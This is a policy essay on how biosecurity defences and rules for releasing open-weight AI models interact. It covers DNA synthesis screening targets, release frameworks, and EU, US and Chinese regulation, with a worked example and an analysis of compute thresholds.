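In August 2026 Steph Guerra's team at RAND published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that the strategy recommends nine measures in four layers: information, materials, detection and response. The strategy is useful for working out what would be lost without controls on models, though RAND did not write it for that scenario.

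Making every model open would weaken the information layer most. This layer includes safeguards on models and managed access to tools and data. Refusals and account bans would stop almost nobody, but governments could still restrict new data that nobody had yet used to train a public model. Guerra wants tiered access for the datasets most vulnerable to misuse.

The materials layer would then be the first serious obstacle for many attackers. It could stop a lone graduate who had good advice from a model but no DNA. It would be less effective against someone whose laboratory already had what he needed, and would probably not stop a state that could make its own DNA. Sentinel is starting a programme on other physical controls, including checks by contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. These would catch some people who avoid ordering DNA.

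Detection would also be harder, because developers would no longer have the blocked requests and account records that Anthropic used to find the network of life scientists. Police would have to rely on other signs, such as a suspicious DNA order or a tip from a colleague. Monrad and colleagues want to combine warnings from across the biological supply chain and pass them to the police. Such a system would become more important as models became more open.

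The response layer would work whichever model an attacker used. It could limit an outbreak and help identify who caused it, but only after people began to fall ill. RAND also treats preparedness as a deterrent, since an attacker has less to gain if doctors can contain the disease quickly. Guerra told RAND that early detection and attribution might slow a state weapons programme, which model safeguards alone would not do. A government worried mainly about states therefore has less reason to restrict open models than one worried about lone attackers.

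Guerra concludes that "we need all of these layers." In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense likewise says that open models and AI-designed sequences leave gaps that no single measure can close. If governments gave up most of the first layer, the other three would have to be much better than they are now.

### How strong screening would have to be

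IFP has published the clearest target for DNA synthesis screening, and Sentinel has adopted it. By 2030, more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or desktop synthesisers should screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Malicious buyers should be unable to tell which suppliers would let an order through, and DNA should stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

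The target is based on the premise that screening is still useful when one supplier is careless, contrary to the common view. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. The comparison is a little too generous, because a car thief steals repeatedly and will probably encounter a transmitter eventually, while someone planning one attack may need only one lot of DNA. Partial coverage also helps less in IFP's own model, where raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing and the benefits grow quickly only above 50% or 60%.

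A simpler calculation shows what the target would mean for an attacker who chose a supplier at random. If 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those recognised the order, the chance of stopping him would be

0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

If an attacker had a 28% chance of getting the DNA on each attempt and could keep trying without consequences, he would have a 63% chance of getting it within three attempts (1 − 0.72³). If the first refusal led to a police visit, his chance would stay at 28%. If he knew which suppliers did not screen, he would not have to guess. Reporting and secrecy therefore matter as much as the quality of the screening software. The American policy makes secrecy difficult because scientists have to find out which suppliers are certified, and an attacker may be able to find out too. A law covering every supplier would largely remove this problem.

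Reaching 80% will take China's cooperation. By IFP's count, 33% of gene-length suppliers are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Mandates in the United States and the EU alone would cover 36%, well below the level at which IFP's model shows much benefit. Adding China would bring the total to 69%, and the rest would have to come from voluntary screening elsewhere. China has its own reasons to prevent an epidemic, but an American law cannot compel a Chinese company that sells only to Chinese customers to screen its orders.

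IFP wants screening to buy time for vaccines and protective equipment, and also wants to delay attackers' access to the most dangerous AI capabilities. It did not set its screening target as a condition for releasing more dangerous models. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more heavily on controls on laboratory work, but they give no figure for how good screening should be. The 2025 expert survey does not provide one either, because its low estimate of the remaining risk assumed both mandatory screening and closed, well-protected models.

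The survey still allows a rough check. Its experts thought that more capable language models could raise the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, a fivefold increase. To cancel that increase, screening would have to stop 80% of the attackers who now get through. IFP's target would stop 72%, even on the generous assumption that today's checks stop nobody. That would offset an increase of about 3.6 times (1 ÷ 0.28), so it might make up for a model that doubled or tripled the danger, but not for a fivefold increase. Deterrence could improve this result, while attacks that needed no synthetic DNA would make it worse.

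Screening is worth making compulsory whatever governments decide about open weights. According to IFP, researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that every £1 spent on mandatory screening in Britain would prevent £3.50 in expected harm from pandemics.

Better screening could also justify a higher capability threshold for open release, but governments should measure the improvement first. The American policy will not take full effect until October 2027. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so today's best closed models could have open equivalents before then. A government that relaxed its controls on models now would rely on checks that most of the world's suppliers are still free to skip. Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that screening may prove less robust than they hoped and say they would then turn to other measures,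 but any weights released in the meantime would stay public.

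## Rules for open release, proposed and in force

Screening DNA orders cannot yet make up for dangerous models, so someone has to decide which weights developers may publish. In most countries each developer decides for itself. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) illustrates the result with two models from May 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1, which then outscored Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, and Anthropic would have kept Opus 4 closed even without that risk, since it has never published the weights of a Claude model. But no common standard required DeepSeek to check for the danger Anthropic had warned about.

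The main proposals would change who decides, or what they have to look at first.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | What happens to a model over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | A risk assessment against shared standards | The developer, using thresholds from government institutes | Vetted researchers get it, others use it in isolation, or it stays closed |
| Compulsory testing | High general ability | A regulator or approved testers | The developer fixes it or keeps the weights |
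| Scheduled release in return for antitrust protection | A lab claims the protection | Independent evaluators | The lab holds it back until it passes |
| Green, yellow and red zones | The worst that someone could make the model do | The developer | Staged or vetted access in yellow, no release in red |
| Duties on hosting sites | Someone uploads a restricted model | The site, under rules from a regulator | The site removes it or checks who downloads it |
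| Liability | Harm | A court | Whoever is responsible pays |
| Export licences | Weights or access would go abroad | A trade ministry | The developer needs permission |

### Tiers, tests and zones

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels would let anyone download most models. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, its developer could give the weights only to credentialed researchers, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated system that doesn't let them copy the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier. Because formal international standards would take too long, the group wants government bodies such as Britain's AISI to write the first thresholds and test methods.

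The scheme's main weakness is that these thresholds do not exist yet and no developer would have to obey them. The government bodies also have different priorities. Britain's concentrates on the most capable models, while Singapore's seems to focus more on particular applications. Experts who agree on the facts can also disagree about urgency. Özcan and colleagues compare reports by the US National Academies and RAND, which both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat by itself and that a user still needed considerable skill. The National Academies, which looked mainly at biological design tools, saw little immediate danger, while RAND looked at language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert level. Two such panels could easily put the same model in different tiers.

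Compulsory testing, which Amodei wants for every sufficiently capable model, would at least make developers check for dangerous capabilities. Testers of an open model would have to remove its safeguards first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because an attacker could do the same. It is not settled what should happen when a model fails. A regulator might forbid publication, or let the developer retrain the model on data without virology and apply again. The second rule would be much easier on open developers and would protect the public about as well, if the filtering worked.

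In the United States, the First Amendment would also constrain a regulator with power to forbid publication. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Including them is prudent after Bernstein's case. A testing law with a published standard, a deadline and a right of appeal would stand a better chance in court than one that left officials wide discretion.

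The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is the most detailed scheme involving a company that publishes frontier weights. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, published it in November 2026. A developer using it considers four things together: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced team could get it to do with further training, and how well society could cope. Open release makes the first three worse. The developer should therefore treat an open model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. Anterola and colleagues' exposure factor has the same effect.

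The developer then assigns the model to a zone. It publishes green models, suspends the release of red ones, and releases yellow ones in stages or only to vetted users. Z.AI gives its own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other people then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights last. According to the reporters Ding and Anderson, Z.AI also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before the weights came out in August.

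Staged release works better for hacking risks than for virology risks, because organisations can fix their software before the full release, while hospitals would have no comparable fix. For biology risks, the developer would have to use the delay to decide whether to publish the model at all.

The framework's main weakness is that the developer grades its own model. The grade is an overall judgment with no numerical score, so a company can easily reach the answer it would like, and Z.AI's business depends on releasing weights. The framework also has a slight ratchet effect, since models well below the closed frontier need only light checks, and more capable models qualify for them as that frontier rises. The framework advises developers to review periodically whether accumulated gains have changed where the threshold should be, but nobody checks that they do.

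### Release after a delay

A lab could also keep each new model closed for a while and publish it later. The wait helps only if defences improve in the meantime or an equally capable open model has already appeared.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that Congress protect American labs from antitrust law if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The labs want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese theft and copying of their models. The proposal is mainly motivated by competition with China, whose open models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones.

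A suitable model would have to be good enough to beat its Chinese rivals, safe enough to publish and too weak to help competitors copy the lab's best work. The think tank believes that such models exist but accepts that the range may be narrow. Open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which leaves a lab little room. If it published a model 12 months after finishing it, better open models would probably be available already, so the release would add little risk but attract few users. If it published after two months, it would have the best open model in the world but add whatever dangers came with that.

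A lab that left out virology, which few customers would miss, could publish sooner.

The trade's weakness is its schedule. A lab that must release a model to the public by a certain date has a reason to prefer lenient evaluators, and the politicians who agreed to the trade would want the models released. When the date and the evaluation conflict, the evaluation should therefore take priority. The trade would also bind only labs that wanted the protection, which excludes Chinese developers.

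### Hosting sites and courts

After a developer publishes a model's weights, the company that hosts the file is the next one that can check who downloads it. Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope distribute a large share of open models, so a regulator would have only a few companies to supervise. A law could require them to verify who downloads the most capable models, or to remove versions altered for harmful use.

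People who re-upload modified models often leave out the original conditions of use, and a site with millions of files cannot inspect them all by hand. Software can sometimes identify a file's base model, and developers can mark weights to make copies recognisable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that a determined person can defeat both methods. Rules for hosts would therefore mainly stop casual users.

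Rules for cloud companies might achieve more with models as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run on their own hardware. Amazon, Microsoft and smaller firms such as Together AI and Fireworks can offer Chinese open models to their customers. Requiring these companies to know their customers and look for signs of weapons work would restore some of the oversight lost when a developer publishes weights. It would do nothing about small models, including most biological design models.

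Developers have tried to control use through licences, without much success. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Liability would add a financial penalty, though it is unsettled who should pay when one person modifies a model and another uses it to do harm. A fair rule might hold each party responsible for what they could have prevented, so that the developer answers for dangers that cheap and predictable tampering would reveal and the modifier answers for dangers they added. But a court would struggle to collect from an anonymous uploader or a company with no assets in the country.

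### Export licences

An export control can quickly take a closed model offline, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Khawam recounts, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to access the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everybody. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* adds that the order came in an unpublished letter and never appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted some trusted partners, and Fable returned on July 1 with extra safeguards.

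Such a letter could not have stopped people from using published weights. American export rules also generally do not cover published technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration put controls on the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

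Khawam argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. If so, the clearest one besides chips is the moment before publication, when a single company holds the model's weights and officials know where to find them. A licence requirement at that point would closely resemble the regime that Bernstein challenged, so it would need the protections that Vagle recommends, none of which an unpublished letter has.

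### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further than any American law on open weights, but it relaxes some rules for open-source models. A developer that publishes the weights, describes the model's design and uses a free and open-source licence need not prepare the technical documents that other developers must keep for regulators and business customers. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

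The relief does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It also has to test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep up its cybersecurity. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, but it has to make the case to the Commission.

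A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to comply and covers biological weapons among other dangers. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model. Mistral, the leading French developer of open models, has reportedly committed to it.

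The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall order would do little about weights that are already published, so the Commission's powers are mostly useful before release.

The Act does not ban outright the publication of a model that is strong in virology, but the developer must judge the remaining risk acceptable and be able to defend that judgment. An honest developer would give little weight to refusals that a user can remove in an afternoon, and would need stronger grounds, such as filtered training data or evidence that the model gave an attacker nothing new.

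The law has a gap for people who make uncensored versions of models. Someone who modifies a model can become responsible for it as a provider, but only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Removing refusals takes a minute fraction of that, so someone who makes a model more dangerous this way may have no duties under this part of the Act, even though the developer who tried to make it safe has many.

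### The United States

No federal law requires a developer to get approval before publishing weights. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety reporting in January 2025, and the White House's voluntary 2026 framework leaves open models unrestricted after release.

California's SB 53 applies to open and closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any further training by the developer. A company that makes such models and has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, report on each new model at release, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

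These laws require companies to disclose what they do, but developers don't need the state's approval to release a model. A developer could report that its model was good at virology and publish the weights the same day. It would break California's law if it lied about the danger or ignored its own safety framework. The law therefore gives some force to a company's existing promises, but it constrains a company less if its framework promises little.

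In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill stricter than California's law, which would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then had the bill rewritten largely along California's lines. The ban would have restricted open models most, because their developers could not have relied on filters and account checks to reduce the risk to a reasonable level.

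### China's draft

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's list of export controls. The public could comment until November 15, and Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft that month.

One part, a registration requirement, has been in force since the day of the announcement. Companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, and must also register exports already under way. Selling a technology abroad or licensing it for use abroad counts as an export, but it is less clear whether posting a free file on the internet does. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer partly to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk.

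Once the rules are final, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its ability is "global leading", which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten.

The third test is very broad. A model could qualify through its general performance, skill in a specialised field, number of users, training efficiency or safety, so a developer could in principle need a licence because its model ranked tenth in the world for safety. The draft does not specify whose rankings count.

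The exemptions offset much of this. In answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, granted more or less as soon as a company applies. Technology that is already public would need no licence, and neither would access through an API, a website or an app. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide, stresses that giving weights to a foreign customer would count as an export even if the Chinese company kept the intellectual property.

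From a safety point of view, it is odd that a private sale of weights to one known customer could need a full review while publication to the whole world would get an automatic licence. The rules make more sense as a way to protect and monitor Chinese technology. Officials would know about each large release in advance and could later stop approving them automatically. Catherine Thorbecke reads the proposal this way in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*.

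Biology appears mostly outside the list's AI entries. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes a proposed ban on exporting specified techniques for genetically modifying pathogens or giving them new abilities. When the commerce ministry explained the AI entries, it mentioned malicious code and attacks on infrastructure but not pathogens. Skill in virology therefore does not seem to be enough by itself to bring a language model under the controls. Officials might still argue that weights containing banned know-how are one way of exporting it.

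The draft would also restrict models based on their training data. It would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as core data, and require licences for models trained on "important" data. One exception covers models in which important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training set, if they also meet other safety conditions. In a training set of 40 trillion tokens, that share is 40 billion tokens, which can hold a great deal of virology. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues used only about 305 million tokens of biology papers when they tried to put knowledge back into their filtered models.

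Chinese companies have become more cautious in the meantime. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before releasing them, according to Ding and Anderson. The timing suggests that the draft contributed to this caution but does not prove it. Alibaba may also want customers to pay for its best model. ChinaTalk points out that the draft could also lead companies to hurry to publish before the rules take effect, since technology already public would be exempt.

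These companies have mostly worried about hacking. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects "the bio ability of the models" to become dangerous soon as well. If he is right, the companies will have to decide whether to cut virology too.

### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a language model with a trillion parameters. The model ranks among the ten best in the world on a public virology test. With its refusals removed, it clearly helps people with biology degrees in laboratory exercises. The company wants to publish the weights worldwide.

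| Rules | Do they cover the model? | What must the company do? | May it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, because training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce the risks | Yes, if it can defend the remaining risk as acceptable |
| California and New York | No, because training took less than 10²⁶ | Nothing for this model | Yes |
| China's draft | Not by size, but perhaps by its virology ranking | Apply for a licence that is automatic for open-sourcing | Yes |
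| Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework | Yes, if it is close to the frontier | Test the most dangerous version that others could make | Probably only to vetted users, or not at all |
| Manhattan Institute's trade | Only if the company claimed antitrust protection | Submit it to independent evaluators | Not until it passes |

Of the three jurisdictions, only the EU would legally require the company to examine the danger. The model used too little computing to be covered by the laws in California and New York. If it had used more than twice as much, the company would have had to publish a report but could still have released the weights. The Chinese draft might cover the model, but only because it was a world leader in virology, and the company would then get its licence automatically.

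Both proposals would be stricter than the rules in force and more likely to stop the release, but neither is law. The company would be free to ignore the framework or to decide that antitrust protection was not worth having.

Changing the model would alter these results more than changing the country would. If the company left virology out of the training data and a well-funded team failed to restore that knowledge, the model would no longer rank in the world's top ten for virology. The EU assessment would then be much easier, the framework would probably put the model in the green zone, and the evaluators would have less reason to object.

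### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

All three jurisdictions count training operations because the number is easy to use. A company knows the approximate count before training starts, outsiders can estimate it, and small developers can tell at once that the rules don't apply to them. A test of biological ability has none of these advantages. But the count doesn't reflect what the computation was used for, which is what a model's danger depends on.

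A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters active at each step × training tokens

Many Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters at each step. One recent Qwen model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, an invented figure, the formula gives 6 × 95 billion × 40 trillion, or about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold. A model of the same size that used every parameter at every step would need about 5.8 × 10²⁶, far above the threshold.

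This explains why China added a test for total size. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by October 20, 2026, and that the largest had used roughly 2 × 10²⁵. So the leading Chinese open models are above the EU's threshold but well below California's. Only four recent Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters, and a company can stay below that size by designing its next model with 1.9 trillion.

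The thresholds work least well for biological design models. The largest version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and about 9 trillion letters of training data, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train by the same formula. That is a fifth of the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of California's. Biden's cancelled order set a much lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Evo 2 would have been well above it. A lower threshold for these models is worth keeping even though the order was cancelled.

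Fixed thresholds also become looser as training methods improve. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year, an equally capable one could take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which would fall below even the threshold for the EU's presumption. A developer that trained its model on a stronger model's answers might get there sooner. Lowering the threshold every year would keep up with this, but it would also cover more and more harmless models.

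Computing power can sensibly decide which models must be tested, but whether a model passes should depend on its biological capabilities. A second trigger would catch smaller models with specialised skills, such as those trained on a large amount of virology or those that score above a set level on a cheap biology test. Most developers' models would meet neither the computing threshold nor the second trigger, so those developers would have nothing further to do.

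### Weights that cross borders

Attackers anywhere can download a model published in any country. A national rule therefore protects people mainly by changing what that country's developers publish. It does little about foreign weights already in circulation.

In the earlier example, ten developers each had a 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model, so the chance that at least one would was 65%. If one country's law stopped three of them, the chance would fall to 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). If it stopped six, the chance would fall to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). Neither law would guarantee that the model stayed private, but both would reduce the risk, by an amount that depends on how many of the likely publishers the government can reach.

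By that measure, China has the most influence over open weights. All of the strongest open language models named so far in 2026, from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3, are Chinese. An American ban on publishing would mostly bind companies whose best models are already closed, so its main effect would be on future releases like gpt-oss. The EU has few frontier developers of its own, but it can make demands of foreign companies that want European customers. Once a developer has tested a model for the EU, it has the results for everyone else too. But a developer with no business in Europe could ignore the Commission and let Europeans download the weights from abroad.

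Controls on closed models can drive people towards open ones. After the Commerce Department's letter, President Macron of France warned that America's ability to "turn off the switch" would damage American AI companies. Customers who fear losing access may turn to open-weight models, and the best of these currently come from China. In mid-2026, Chinese models processed roughly 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to National Law Review. A government that restricts its own closed models for safety may therefore leave more of the world using models without safeguards.

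One country acting alone can still gain time. If American labs withheld models with a dangerous ability and Chinese labs kept releasing theirs openly, the delay would last only until the Chinese models caught up. If China also stopped such releases, the delay would last until developers in a third country caught up, which would probably take longer because they have less money and fewer chips.

China and the United States could do this under different laws, as long as both tested for the same biological abilities and stopped publication at about the same level. Each could enforce the rule on its own companies. China's draft already provides for a register and a licence that an official could refuse, but the commerce ministry would have to stop granting the licence automatically to models that failed a biology test. The United States has no equivalent power over published weights and would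 have to create one that its courts would accept.
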